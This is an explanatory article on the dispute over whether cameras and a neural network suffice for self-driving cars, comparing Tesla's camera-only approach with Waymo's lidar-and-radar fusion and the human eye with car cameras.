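# Are cameras and a neural network enough for a self-driving car? The dispute over machine and biological perception

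## What is the dispute about, and what is on the road today?

Some builders of self-driving cars think a car can drive itself with ordinary cameras and a neural network, a computer program that learns from examples. They reason that people drive with two imperfect eyes and a brain, so a car should be able to drive with cheap artificial versions of both.

The idea that cameras and a neural network are enough for a self-driving car is informally called "crappy cameras plus a neural network". Tesla, Elon Musk's electric-car maker, is the company most committed to it. Critics respond with two arguments that are easy to confuse.

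Some say that a car needs other sensors besides cameras. The first lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is "Cameras are incredible, but they aren't enough." Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also fits its cars with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves.

Other critics dispute the comparison with human drivers. An eye adapts to a huge range of light and keeps turning towards whatever matters, and the brain has years of practice at guessing what other people will do. These critics argue that describing the eye and brain as a camera and a network leaves out most of what makes human driving work. In their view, a car needs capacities closer to those of a living visual system, which adding lidar would not supply.

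These are separate claims, and a person can hold either, both or neither. Someone who wants more sensors may think today's networks are adequate once lidar gives them reliable distances. A person who wants something closer to biology may agree with Tesla that vision is enough in principle, and think only that nobody has yet built a machine that sees well enough. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, an essay on the Tesla and Waymo approaches, Miller leans towards both claims, arguing that cameras have limits which software alone seems unable to remove and that human eyes have abilities which cameras lack. Someone who rejects both claims roughly shares Tesla's position.

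The camera-only car, without lidar or radar, is an older idea than the car that combines several kinds of sensor. Miller traces it to the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns, who put cameras and computers into two Mercedes sedans in 1994 and a year later had a system that could drive itself for 95% of a 1,600-kilometre trip. It coped badly with sudden changes, such as a car cutting in. Between 2004 and 2007, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a series of races in the desert and in a mock city. No vehicle finished the first race, but five finished the second, and Miller credits the winner's success to sensor fusion, which means combining data from several kinds of sensor into one estimate of the surroundings. Fusion became the industry default until Tesla broke with it in 2016, betting that neural networks had become good enough to make up for what cameras lack. Cost was also a factor.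 By Miller's figures for 2019, a Waymo might carry more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to a car.

### Sensors, networks and drivers

A camera records light as a grid of brightness and colour values, but it does not measure distance. Lidar sends out laser pulses and works out distance from the time they take to return; an echo from something 25 metres away arrives after about 170 billionths of a second. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of what reflects them. In Miller's terms, lidar and radar are "active" sensors because they supply their own signal, while a camera is "passive" because it depends on light from the sun, street lamps or headlights.

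A neural network consists of many simple units joined by adjustable weights. Engineers run a procedure that gradually changes the weights until the network's outputs match a large set of examples, called training data, rather than writing its rules themselves. For a driving network, these examples are mostly recordings from real cars. Even a very large collection will contain few or no examples of some road events, and these rare situations are a problem for every system, whatever its sensors.

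Two more terms concern responsibility, and a car's hardware doesn't determine which one applies. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a person must watch the road and stay ready to take over. A driverless car operates with no person responsible for watching the road or taking over, though people may still be involved. For example, remote staff can help Waymo's cars when they run into problems (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

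### Four links between the street and the brakes

Suppose a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb at dusk, 25 metres ahead of a car doing 30 miles an hour. The car covers a little over 13 metres each second and needs about 13 metres to stop, even with hard braking on a dry road. That leaves 12 metres, or roughly nine-tenths of a second, before it must start braking. In that time, any self-driving system has to sense the woman, recognise her, predict her movement and decide how to respond.

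Sensing is the collection of raw data. At dusk, the coat and the hedge behind it may differ by only a few brightness levels in the camera image, and if the camera records no difference, no later step can recover one. Lidar pulses bounce off the coat in any light, though dark cloth returns fewer of them.

Recognition turns the data into a description of the scene, such as a person 25 metres ahead at the kerb, moving left at walking pace. Engineers usually call this perception. It can go wrong even with excellent data, for example if the network classifies the person as a signpost or discards them as a shadow.

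Prediction covers the next few seconds, in which she might keep walking, stop or jump back. If the car did not slow, it would reach her in just under two seconds. By then, at an ordinary walking pace, she would be about two and a half metres from the kerb, well inside the lane. A system that assumes she will wait at the kerb has made an error in prediction, even if it has located her perfectly.

Decision is choosing how to respond, whether by braking, steering or both, and how hard. A car can get every earlier step right and still brake too late.

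Waymo describes its software in nearly the same order, as a system that first identifies what is around the car, predicts many possible paths for each road user, then plans a route, speed and steering. A Waymo help page for riders, *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads*, shortens this to "Sense, Solve, Go".

The later sections sort crashes by the link in the chain that failed, because the remedy depends on it. A new kind of sensor can fix sensing and make recognition easier, but it does much less for a car that locates every traffic cone correctly and still drives into the roadworks. In November 2026, after several Waymos had entered a closed stretch of freeway, California's regulator demanded evidence that the cars can both detect and respond to such hazards, according to Sataua. Detection, at the start of the chain, is a question about sensors, but response comes at the end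 and is not.

Sorting failures by job is harder when a car uses an end-to-end network, which is trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving commands. The network still has to do all four jobs, but it may produce no readable result between them, so an investigator has to infer from the car's behaviour which one went wrong. Waymo cites this opacity as a reason for running a separate layer that checks each path the main system proposes and can block it.

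### Tesla in December 2026

Tesla sells driver assistance and also runs a driverless taxi service, and people often confuse the two. The driver assistance product, Full Self-Driving, changes lanes and recognises traffic signals, but the driver must supervise it constantly. Tesla added "Supervised" to the name in early 2024, and Miller calls the resulting name an oxymoron.

Tesla's taxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars and a safety monitor in each. By August 2026 the cars appeared to be running without supervisors, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). On 3 September Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026) describes a rider guide according to which the car relies on camera-based vision,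 and mentions a button that makes it pull over when it is safe. Xinhua doesn't give the number of cameras, but Miller, writing in late 2025 when the car was still in development, reported eight, with no lidar or radar.

Texas had 420 Tesla autonomous vehicles registered at the time of the launch, 45 of them Cybercabs. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* puts the whole fleet at more than 1,300 in early December, based on a website that uses crowd-sourced and public data. Cybercabs run in Austin and Dallas, and Miami is due to follow on 10 December. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), a Chinese report on the Fort Worth opening in November, lists seven cities where Tesla's taxis carry no safety staff: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. 界面新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (2026) counts eight and includes California, presumably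 because of a service there that still has staff on board.

Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari points out that it did not say whether supervised miles count. Three months earlier the figure was one million unsupervised miles, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. If the new total is also unsupervised, the fleet drove nine million miles in about 90 days. That is 77 miles a day for each of 1,300 cars, and more if the fleet was smaller in the autumn. A taxi can drive that far, so the new total could be entirely unsupervised, but the calculation doesn't show that it is.

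Tesla says that Cybercabs could reach private buyers by the end of 2026. Dow (2026) objects in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that the owners would not be able to use them.

### Waymo in December 2026

Waymo runs two generations of car. The older one is a converted Jaguar I-PACE, recognisable by the dome on its roof. *What Are Those Spinning Domes On Top Of Waymo Cars For?* (Theresa, 2026) explains that the dome holds a long-range lidar and a ring of cameras, while other lidars around the body cover the area close to the car. The newer one, the Ojai, carries Waymo's sixth-generation system. Waymo (2024) listed that system's sensors as 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, plus microphones for detecting sirens. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* compares those numbers with the Jaguar's.

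| Car | Cameras | Lidars | Radars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Jaguar I-PACE (fifth generation) | 29 | 5 | 6 |
| Waymo Ojai (sixth generation) | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| Tesla Cybercab (Miller's late-2025 figure) | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Between the two generations Waymo removed 16 cameras, one lidar and no radars, so most of the reduction was in the one sensor that both sides agree a car must have. Waymo (2026) explains that a new 17-megapixel camera chip lets fewer cameras cover the same surroundings, and that the cameras have built-in systems to clean off rain and grime. Lidar and radar are supposed to fill in where a camera's view is poor.

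Most Waymos on the road are probably still Jaguars. *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported about 300 of the newer Ojais in service in August, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported a total fleet of 4,000 in October, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027. So Waymo's safety record, which by its own count is far better than that of human drivers, comes overwhelmingly from cars with more sensors than the ones it is now building.

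Sources differ on how many cities Waymo serves. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 at the start of September, after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened. Las Vegas followed on 14 September, which would make 15, but Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, counts 16 metropolitan areas. The fleet is spread very unevenly among them. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, compared with dozens in San Antonio or Denver.

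Waymo says it gives more than half a million rides a week, all of them on surface streets since it paused its driverless freeway trips in November. State records support a number of that size. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 rides in California alone in September, or about 357,000 a week. The cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

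The two services differ in more than their sensors. Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June, at least 27 times the figure in Tesla's December claim. It also makes a detailed map of each area before it starts there, including kerbs and crosswalks, and its software uses the map as one more input. Musk has called such maps a mistake, arguing that a car relying on them will fail when the street changes. A gap between the two safety records could therefore come from lidar, the maps, the checking layer or experience, and the records alone are not enough to separate these causes.

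### Other companies

Most other companies' approaches fall between Tesla's and Waymo's. Mobileye, an Israeli company, supplies camera-based driver assistance to many carmakers but adds radar and lidar for driverless operation. Wayve, a London company, trains end-to-end networks that carmakers can use with cameras alone or with radar and lidar as well. The Chinese carmaker XPeng put lidar into production cars in 2021 but began leaving it out of new models in 2024 in favour of a mainly camera-based system.

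## Does the fact that people drive by eye show that cars can drive by camera?

Tesla made its best-known case for cameras on 22 April 2019 at Autonomy Day, an event for investors. Andrej Karpathy, then the company's senior director of AI, reminded the audience that they had all driven there using vision and their own "neural net". "You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes," he said, as Miller quotes him. This is the argument from human driving, that because people drive by eye, a car can drive by camera.

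At the same event Elon Musk called lidar "a fool's errand". In CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) he also predicts that every rival will drop it. But the Teslas of 2019 didn't rely on cameras alone. New Atlas reported that the new computer Musk presented combined the cameras' video with data from radar, GPS, motion sensors and ultrasonic sensors. Musk preferred radar to lidar because he thought a sensor that supplies its own signal should use a wavelength that passes through things that block visible light. He didn't object to lidar in general, and had led the project to build one for docking SpaceX's craft with the space station.

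Tesla dropped radar two years later. Its first-quarter report for 2021, quoted in The Driven's *No need for radar* (2021), called a vision-only system "ultimately all that is needed for full autonomy". Karpathy explained in a talk, covered by CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop*, that the cameras and network had become something like a hundred times better than the radar, so the radar mostly contributed noise. That claim is about Tesla's own equipment and doesn't depend on how people drive. Electrek recalls that in 2016 Tesla included a forward-facing radar in the hardware it advertised as sufficient for full self-driving, even though people drove without radar then too.

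In October 2021 Musk posted that humans drive with eyes and biological neural nets, so cameras and silicon neural nets are the "only way" to a general solution, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk reportedly demanded cameras over radar in self-driving cars* (2021). The word "only" goes too far, because human drivers can show that one way of driving works without showing that a car with lidar would fail.

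George Hotz, whose company Comma sells a driver-assistance device, makes the same argument in a 2024 podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 221 George Hotz on Open-Source Driving Assistance*. According to Tubegraph's summary, he says that humans are the only system that can drive cars, and that a human has two cameras. Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver by then, but Hotz dismissed its cars as "fancy remote control cars" because they kept to mapped areas and relied on remote staff.

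Tesla still argues this way. When asked why he was so sure that cameras were enough, Ashok Elluswamy, the head of its AI team, asked how the questioner had got there that day. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) said that self-driving is "not a sensor problem" because the cameras already supply enough information and the difficulty is extracting it.

### Roads built for eyes, and lidar as a crutch

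Karpathy separately argued at Autonomy Day that signs, lane markings and traffic lights were made for human sight, so the information on the road is visual. In a post on 29 April 2021, quoted by Gizmodo, Musk likewise described the road system as designed for "biological neural nets with optical imagers".

This is a good argument for putting cameras on a car. Lidar can't detect whether a traffic light is red or green, as Waymo accepts. But the argument doesn't show that cameras are enough, because much of what a car must avoid hitting, such as the woman in the dark coat, isn't part of the road's design and wasn't made easy to see.

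Karpathy also called lidar a crutch. Packt's *Tesla Autonomy Day takeaways* quotes him as saying that it "sidesteps" visual recognition, which he considered the problem that matters, and produces fast demonstrations that give a false sense of progress. Musk said that lidar becomes worthless "once you solve vision". In AI Podcast's *Elon is the iOS*, Hotz agreed that lidar is a crutch, but his reason was that he thought companies used it mainly to locate the car on a map to within centimetres, which a good driver doesn't need to do.

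Musk's version assumes that a car with solved vision would see well in all conditions, but better recognition doesn't help when too little light reaches the camera. Karpathy's objection is that getting distances directly from lidar keeps engineers from solving recognition. Musk said at Autonomy Day that Tesla's first driverless taxis would be running in 2020. Tesla's service opened about five years late, still with safety monitors on board, and by then Waymo had been running driverless taxis for years. Lidar evidently didn't stop Waymo's engineers from solving recognition well enough to do that. It may have made their cars expensive and slow to spread, which was Karpathy's other complaint in 2021.

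### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument from human driving needs all of these:

1. People drive safely enough for their driving to count as a success.
2. People drive by vision alone.
3. A camera delivers to a computer what an eye delivers to a brain.
4. A neural network can do with that input what the brain does with it.
5. Matching human drivers is the goal.

If all five premises hold, cameras and a neural network are enough. Those who make the argument usually state only that people drive by vision and leave the listener to supply the rest.

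### Do people drive safely enough?

Hotz and Karpathy agree about cameras but seem to disagree about how well people drive. Hotz calls people "absurdly good drivers", according to Tubegraph, and cites a rate of about one death per 100 million miles in most developed countries. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would go more than 8,000 years between fatal crashes. In a 2021 talk, Karpathy described drivers as "meat computers" who check Instagram at 80 miles an hour, and he said people are "not good at driving". Miller agrees with Karpathy and puts the worldwide toll at about 1.19 million deaths a year.

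Both can be right, because people drive an enormous number of miles. The argument from human driving depends on Hotz's figure, which measures how well an eye and a brain perform per mile. The figure may even understate their ability. Miller writes that human error contributes to more than 90% of crashes, and if much of that error comes from distraction or drink, the fault lies with drivers who weren't looking properly rather than with eyesight. Neither Miller nor Karpathy works out how much of the error comes from those causes.

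### Do people drive by eye alone?

People don't drive by eye alone. A driver often hears a siren before the ambulance comes into view. Miller adds screeching tyres and shouted warnings, and also the body's sense of its own position and movement, through which a driver feels acceleration, vibration and loss of grip. The balance organs of the inner ear contribute to that feeling, and so does the steering wheel, which goes light when the front tyres start to slide. When John Krafcik ran Waymo, he used the comparison with human drivers to argue against camera-only cars. 9to5Google quotes him likening Waymo's mix of sensors to a person's five senses, which are more useful together.

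Deaf people can hold driving licences in the United States and Britain, but no country will license someone who is totally blind. Drivers therefore need sight, while hearing is useful but not essential.

The feel of the road is harder to do without. The car that met the woman in the dark coat had 25 metres in which to stop and needed about 13 on a dry road. With half the grip it would need about 26, so it couldn't stop before reaching her even if it braked immediately. A driver who had felt the tyres slip at the previous corner would probably have slowed down already.

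Cars can have equivalents of these senses cheaply. Anti-lock brakes already use sensors that measure how fast each wheel is turning, which reveal a slide directly. Elluswamy says that Tesla's network takes in sound, speed and steering as well as video from eight cameras, and that Tesla has an audio model for noises such as sirens. A Tesla is camera-only in the sense that matters to the dispute with Waymo, since it has no lidar or radar, but like a person, it doesn't drive by vision alone.

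People also use senses other than sight to drive, so the premise is false as people usually state it, but correcting it does little to weaken Tesla's argument. Krafcik's comparison also proves less than it seems to. None of those other senses gives a precise distance to a pedestrian, which is the main thing lidar would add.

Head movement is different because it is part of seeing. A driver turns to check the blind spot and leans forward at a junction to look past a parked van. Karpathy lists the need to turn the head as a human defect, since a car with cameras on every side sees in all directions at once. That is fair for the blind spot, but at the junction the driver has an advantage. A camera bolted to the car can't lean, so the car has to creep forward to get a new view.

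### Is the eye a bad camera?

The "crappy cameras" half of the slogan has a precedent in the work of Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physicist and physiologist who measured the optics of living eyes and found them poor. In *Recent Progress of the Theory of Vision* (1873), he reports that the front surface of most eyes curves unevenly, so vertical and horizontal lines at the same distance can't both be perfectly sharp. The lens is slightly cloudy, and its fibres spread out along six axes, which is why stars appear to have rays. Where the optic nerve leaves the eye, there is a blind spot wide enough to hide eleven full moons in a row. He wrote that if an optician sold him an instrument with all these defects, he would feel justified in "giving him back his instrument".

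Helmholtz says in the same passage that he is judging the eye "on purely optical grounds". The physicist Frank Allen, who thought that later writers had exaggerated the remark, collected other passages in which Helmholtz says that the defects largely counteract one another. In ordinary light, the eye's image is barely less exact than the spacing of its receptors allows. Helmholtz did not conclude that a bad sensor is good enough if a brain sits behind it, or that a modern camera should do better still.

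Helmholtz's main explanation for how people cope with such an eye was that they move it. Sharp vision covers a patch about the size of a fingernail at arm's length, and the rest of the picture is only "roughly sketched in". People don't notice because the eye turns so quickly to whatever they want to see. Helmholtz considered this speed the eye's chief advantage over other optical instruments.

A car's cameras are fixed in place, but they make up for that by covering every direction at once. Whether they provide as much information as a moving eye depends on measurable things, such as how fine a detail each resolves and how well each handles glare and darkness. Miller thinks human eyes are still better at night. Elluswamy says the cameras supply enough information, but he takes this for granted.

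### Can a network do the brain's part?

Helmholtz had a second explanation, now called unconscious inference. The eye supplies signs, and the brain has learned from experience what they usually mean, so it draws conclusions about solid objects and distances without our being aware of it. Illusions happen when the brain applies a normally reliable conclusion to an unusual image.

This sounds a lot like a neural network that learns from examples instead of following built-in rules. But Helmholtz insisted that the meaning of what people see "depends upon experiment, and not upon mere observation". He gave the example of a child who turns a toy over and over, and so learns which movements produce which views. Someone who only watched would know that certain things tend to occur together, but not that a person could produce them at will.

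Hotz ran into a version of this problem at Comma. According to Tubegraph, his first network learned to predict the steering wheel angle from a camera image. It scored well on recorded drives but couldn't hold a straight line on a motorway. The recordings showed only the results of human steering, so when a slight mistake put the car a little to one side, the view differed from anything in training and the network's next mistake was worse. Comma responded by shifting real video sideways in a simulator and training the network to steer back. Tesla has built a second network that generates video for all eight cameras in response to the driving network's actions, mainly to test the driving network.

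So engineers can give a network something like experiment, and the results can be impressive. Elluswamy showed clips of one Tesla waiting for a line of chickens to cross, including a straggler, and of another braking before the car in front had finished skidding into a barrier. Tesla chose the clips, so they show what the network can do but not how often it fails. Elluswamy also described the difficulty of turning about 30 seconds of input into two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. That input amounts to roughly two billion tokens, the small pieces into which a network divides its data. The network can easily learn to react to something that merely tends to be present when drivers brake.

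The way a network learns also weakens the comparison with the brain. Elluswamy says that Tesla's fleet can generate 500 years of driving data a day, from which the company picks the unusual parts. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, after a childhood spent learning to see. Hotz, a firm believer in cameras, concedes that networks train on far more driving than any person does and still generalise less well. Musk conceded something similar in his April 2021 post, writing that "a major part of real-world AI has to be solved" first.

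### What human driving proves

Human driving shows that at least one system that senses the road mainly through light can drive, with about one death per 100 million miles. Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo accepts this in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, but argues that weak sensing stops a car from becoming much safer than people.

Human driving proves that the human eye and brain together can drive by sight, while Tesla claims that eight particular cameras and a particular computer can. Supporting Tesla's claim requires showing that the cameras capture enough information and that the network can use it, and human driving is evidence for neither. It does rule out the view that driving by sight is impossible in principle, but few critics hold that view.

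Extra sensing can make up for a weak network. Elluswamy says lidar did this in the DARPA races, when software couldn't extract enough from a camera image. A strong network can make up for weak sensing only by guessing from context, as Musk says Tesla's does when it predicts the road beyond a blind bend. Guessing works for bends because they follow patterns, but not for a pedestrian whom the camera failed to record.

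Tesla's taxis carry passengers in several cities without lidar, radar or safety staff. This proves that a car can drive by camera, so the analogy with human drivers is no longer needed to show it. It is still unclear how safely the taxis drive and in what conditions.

### A stronger version of the argument

Hardly anyone on either side thinks the goal is just to match human drivers. Miller asks why cars should be held to human limits when they could have lasers. Hotz talks of software perhaps ten times better than a human driver. Musk, quoted in AI Magazine (2025), now says that if two eyes and a biological network can drive, eight cameras and a silicon network should do "dramatically better".

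That argument is better than Karpathy's original because it relies on the ways a car differs from a person, most of which he lists in his 2021 talk. A computer reacts in well under 100 milliseconds, while a person takes about 250. The car sees in every direction and is never distracted by a phone. It doesn't need to work like a brain or have two eyes.

The case of the woman in the dark coat shows how much these advantages matter. At 30 miles an hour, a person who reacts in 250 milliseconds travels about 3.4 metres before braking, and a computer that takes 100 travels 1.3. The car has 12 metres more than it needs for braking, so both stop in time. Attention makes a much bigger difference than reaction speed. A driver who glances at a phone for one second as the woman steps out travels another 13 metres before braking and hits her at about 18 miles an hour.

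But this version loses some of the support it had from the comparison with people. The less a car resembles a human driver, the less we can learn from human driving about the car's strengths and weaknesses. Suppose the camera can't separate the coat from the hedge until the car is 12 metres away. The computer reacts in 100 milliseconds and the car brakes as hard as it can, but it still hits her at about 13 miles an hour. A camera-only car is safer than a person if it avoids more crashes by never looking away than it causes by seeing too late or misjudging what it sees, and only crash records can establish whether it does.

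## How does the eye compare with a car's camera?

The argument from human driving depends on the assumption that a camera gives a computer what an eye gives a brain. The eye and the camera both use a lens to focus light onto a sensitive surface. After that they work differently, and engineers can measure most of the differences.

*Sensor Fusion* (Schoettle, 2017), a University of Michigan report, compared human drivers with automated cars. Schoettle rated eyes above cameras for detecting objects, for range and for bad weather, and cameras above eyes only in the dark. He rated them equal at recognising objects, judging distance and following lanes. He concluded that people still had the advantage overall and that a car would need several kinds of sensor to match them. His ratings of "good", "fair" and "poor" are summary judgements, and both cameras and networks have improved a great deal since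 2017.

### What the retina does

Light that enters the eye lands on the retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back that contains two kinds of light-sensitive cell. The eye's cones, about six million of them, work in daylight and provide colour vision. Rods work in dim light, don't provide colour vision, and are about 20 times as numerous, according to Scientific American's *Designing Cameras That Work Like Eyes*.

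When a photon, the smallest packet of light, hits one of these cells, it twists a molecule inside. A chain of chemical reactions then amplifies that change into a signal strong enough to drive a nerve cell. In a completely dark room, a person can notice a source that emits only about five photons.

Each cell in the retina also adjusts its own sensitivity to the light it receives, so the cells that face a bright sky become less sensitive while those that face a shaded doorway become more sensitive. A simple camera sets one exposure for the whole picture, and an exposure that suits the doorway turns the sky white.

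The small patch of sharp vision that Helmholtz described comes from the fovea, a pit near the middle of the retina where cones are densely packed. The fovea covers about two degrees of the view. Its centre has no rods, which is why a faint star can vanish when someone looks straight at it.

The eyes jump about three times a second to point the fovea at something new, and they tremble slightly between jumps. Vision depends on this trembling because the retina stops signalling when nothing changes. In 1804 the Swiss physician Ignaz Troxler noticed that objects fade from view when the eyes keep still.

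Layers of nerve cells within the eye then combine the signals from neighbouring receptors. Some cells respond to movement in a particular direction, others to a bright spot surrounded by darkness. The optic nerve has only about a million fibres for more than 100 million receptors, so the brain receives mainly contrasts and changes. An ordinary digital camera instead outputs the brightness of every pixel in every frame, even if nothing has changed.

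### How sharply can each of them see?

Someone with 20/20 vision can make out details one sixtieth of a degree across, so a camera needs 60 pixels per degree, one for each such detail, to match it. Someone with 20/40 vision must stand 20 feet from a sign that a person with normal sight can read from 40 feet, and the equivalent camera has 30 pixels per degree. Dividing 1,200 by a camera's pixels per degree gives the second number in the equivalent vision fraction.

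A camera with 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree view has about 26 pixels per degree, equivalent to 20/47 vision. The main front camera in Tesla's previous generation of hardware had roughly this resolution. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Tesla then replaced three 1.2-megapixel front cameras with two of 5 megapixels. Not Tesla App's *Tesla's HW3 and HW4 Cameras* compared images from the two generations and found that number plates unreadable in the old images were legible in the new ones.

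The new front camera saves video 2,896 pixels wide. The angle each lens covers is less certain. Tesla said that on its earlier cars the wide front lens covered 120 degrees and the forward-looking side cameras covered 90. A common estimate for the main front camera is 50 degrees. The calculations below assume the current lenses are similar.

| Camera | Pixels across | Angle | Pixels per degree | Acuity |
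|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous main front camera | 1,280 | 50° | 26 | 20/47 |
| Current main front camera | 2,896 | 50° | 58 | 20/21 |
| Current wide front camera | 2,896 | 120° | 24 | 20/50 |
| Side camera, full resolution | 2,896 | 90° | 32 | 20/37 |
| Side camera, half resolution | 1,448 | 90° | 16 | 20/75 |

The table has two rows for the side camera because Tesla's side cameras save clips at half the front camera's pixel width and height. The driving network may receive more detail than the saved clips contain.

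Krafcik, the former Waymo chief, thinks Tesla's cameras see much less sharply than people do. In an interview quoted in Electrek's *Waymo founder John Krafcik* (2026), he described a car with seven 5-megapixel cameras, all but one of them wide-angle. He said that spreading the pixels over such a wide view makes the effective vision "more like 20/60 or 20/70". The rest of the cameras, he said, "wouldn't even pass a DMV vision test", the eye test for an American driving licence, which requires 20/40 in most states.

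Krafcik's estimate of 20/60 or 20/70 is too harsh for the main front camera, which has close to 20/20 vision. It is a little harsh for the wide front camera too, since a 2,896-pixel camera would have to cover 145 to 170 degrees to be that weak. It is about right for the side cameras if the network receives their images at half resolution. Krafcik is correct that the wide front camera would fail the licence test, but the main camera beside it would pass.

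The test also matters less for some hazards than for others. The woman in the dark coat, 25 metres away, fills more than 90 pixels from head to foot even in the wide camera, which is plenty. A 30-centimetre box lying on a motorway 100 metres ahead fills about four pixels in the wide camera and ten in the main one. A car doing 70 miles an hour needs about 70 metres to brake on a dry road, so it would have to recognise the box at about that distance.

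A person has 20/20 vision only where they are looking. As a rough rule, acuity halves about two and a half degrees from the centre of gaze and falls to around 20/100 at ten degrees. By that rule, a 20/50 camera is sharper than the human eye beyond about four degrees from the centre of gaze. A driver reading a road sign sees the opposite kerb only as a blur, while a Tesla's cameras cover both and, as Miller points out, don't get tired.

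Dickmanns' cars in the 1990s copied the eye more closely. Miller describes a wide-angle pair of cameras beside a telephoto pair, with software that concentrated its limited computing power on the interesting parts of the view. Cameras with more pixels have made this design less necessary. Seven cameras, each 2,896 pixels wide and placed edge to edge, could cover the full circle at about 56 pixels per degree, in a band some 33 degrees high. Tesla's cameras overlap instead, which helps the car judge distance but leaves fewer pixels for detail.

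These are best cases for the camera, because a pixel count doesn't show whether the lens can deliver that much detail. Gong and Zhong (2026) list the physical limits in *Vision Sensing for Intelligent Driving*, an article in the journal *Engineering*. Light spreads slightly as it passes through any opening, and it spreads more through a smaller lens, so it is hard to build a camera that is both tiny and sharp. Most chips also have a grid of colour filters over the pixels, which cuts colour resolution to about a quarter, a loss that matters when the camera is viewing a distant traffic light.

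The eye can also do better than its 20/20 rating implies. *Human Eye Visual Hyperacuity* (2017) describes how people detect finer detail than the size and number of their receptors seem to allow. The usual example is seeing a tiny sideways break in a line. Software can do something similar by comparing the brightness of neighbouring pixels, so this isn't a clear advantage for the eye.

### Bright light, darkness and glare

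Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light an eye or camera can detect. Engineers measure it in decibels, and every 20 decibels multiplies the ratio by ten, so 120 decibels is a million to one. Gong and Zhong put the human eye at about 160 decibels and car sensors at 120 to 140, so by their figures the eye's range is 10 to 100 times wider.

Scientific American gives the eye a dynamic range of a million to one, or 120 decibels, which is no better than a good car sensor's. This figure and the other estimate for the eye, which is a hundred times higher, probably measure different things. The eye takes about half an hour to adapt fully to darkness, and a driver entering a tunnel can't use a range that depends on such slow changes. TParts' *Tesla's Secret "IMX00N" Sensor Discovery*, a parts seller's blog post, gives Tesla's current chip a range of 120 decibels. If that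 is right, the chip could match the eye's range or have only a hundredth of it, depending on which figure for the eye is correct.

Software can throw away much of what the chip records. An ordinary picture file has only 256 brightness levels to cover a range of a million to one. Suppose the hedge behind the woman is 20% brighter than her coat and both are near the dark end of that range. If the levels are equal steps, each step is about 4,000 times the darkest light, so the coat and hedge come out the same. If the levels are logarithmic, each of the range's roughly 20 doublings gets about 13 levels, and the coat and hedge end up three levels apart. A network that takes the chip's raw readings loses nothing at this stage. Software changes of this kind have probably narrowed the gap with the eye as much as better chips have.

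Glare is harder to deal with because it happens before the light reaches the chip. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani, 2024) starts from an ideal camera, in which a single point of light would illuminate a single pixel. In a real camera, light scatters and reflects inside the lens and the camera body, and some of it reaches every other part of the image. Glare affects car cameras more than good photographic cameras because manufacturers tend to use simpler lenses without anti-glare coatings to save money and space.

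Suppose an approaching headlight is a million times brighter than the woman's coat, and one hundred-thousandth of its brightness spreads over that part of the image. The stray light is then ten times as bright as the coat. The hedge, which was 20% brighter than the coat, now appears less than 2% brighter. A chip with a wider dynamic range would record this washed-out image accurately, but the woman would still be very hard to see.

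Engineers can partly undo this by photographing a small light in a dark room to measure how a particular camera spreads light, then using that measurement to subtract the spread from later pictures. The subtraction fails when a light source is so bright that its pixels reach their maximum value, because the picture doesn't record how much light there was to spread. Alam and colleagues estimate the missing brightness from places that should be almost black, assuming that any light there is stray. They found that this helped networks detect and track objects in a laboratory model of a tunnel and in night-time driving images. The method needs enough dark areas in the picture, and it assumes that a hood blocks light from outside the view.

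Even good coatings don't eliminate flare. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how the flashing lights of emergency vehicles affect driver-assistance cameras, notes that no lens is entirely immune. It adds that scratches from everyday use make flare worse, so a car's cameras may become more prone to glare as they age.

Human eyes scatter light too, and Helmholtz complained about the slight cloudiness of the lens. Oncoming headlights dazzle drivers as well as cameras. A driver can lower the sun visor, squint or look towards the kerb, but a camera fixed behind the windscreen cannot. The car can still slow down in strong glare, as Miller says a sensible driver does. We would have to look at Tesla's crash record to find out whether its cars have done so.

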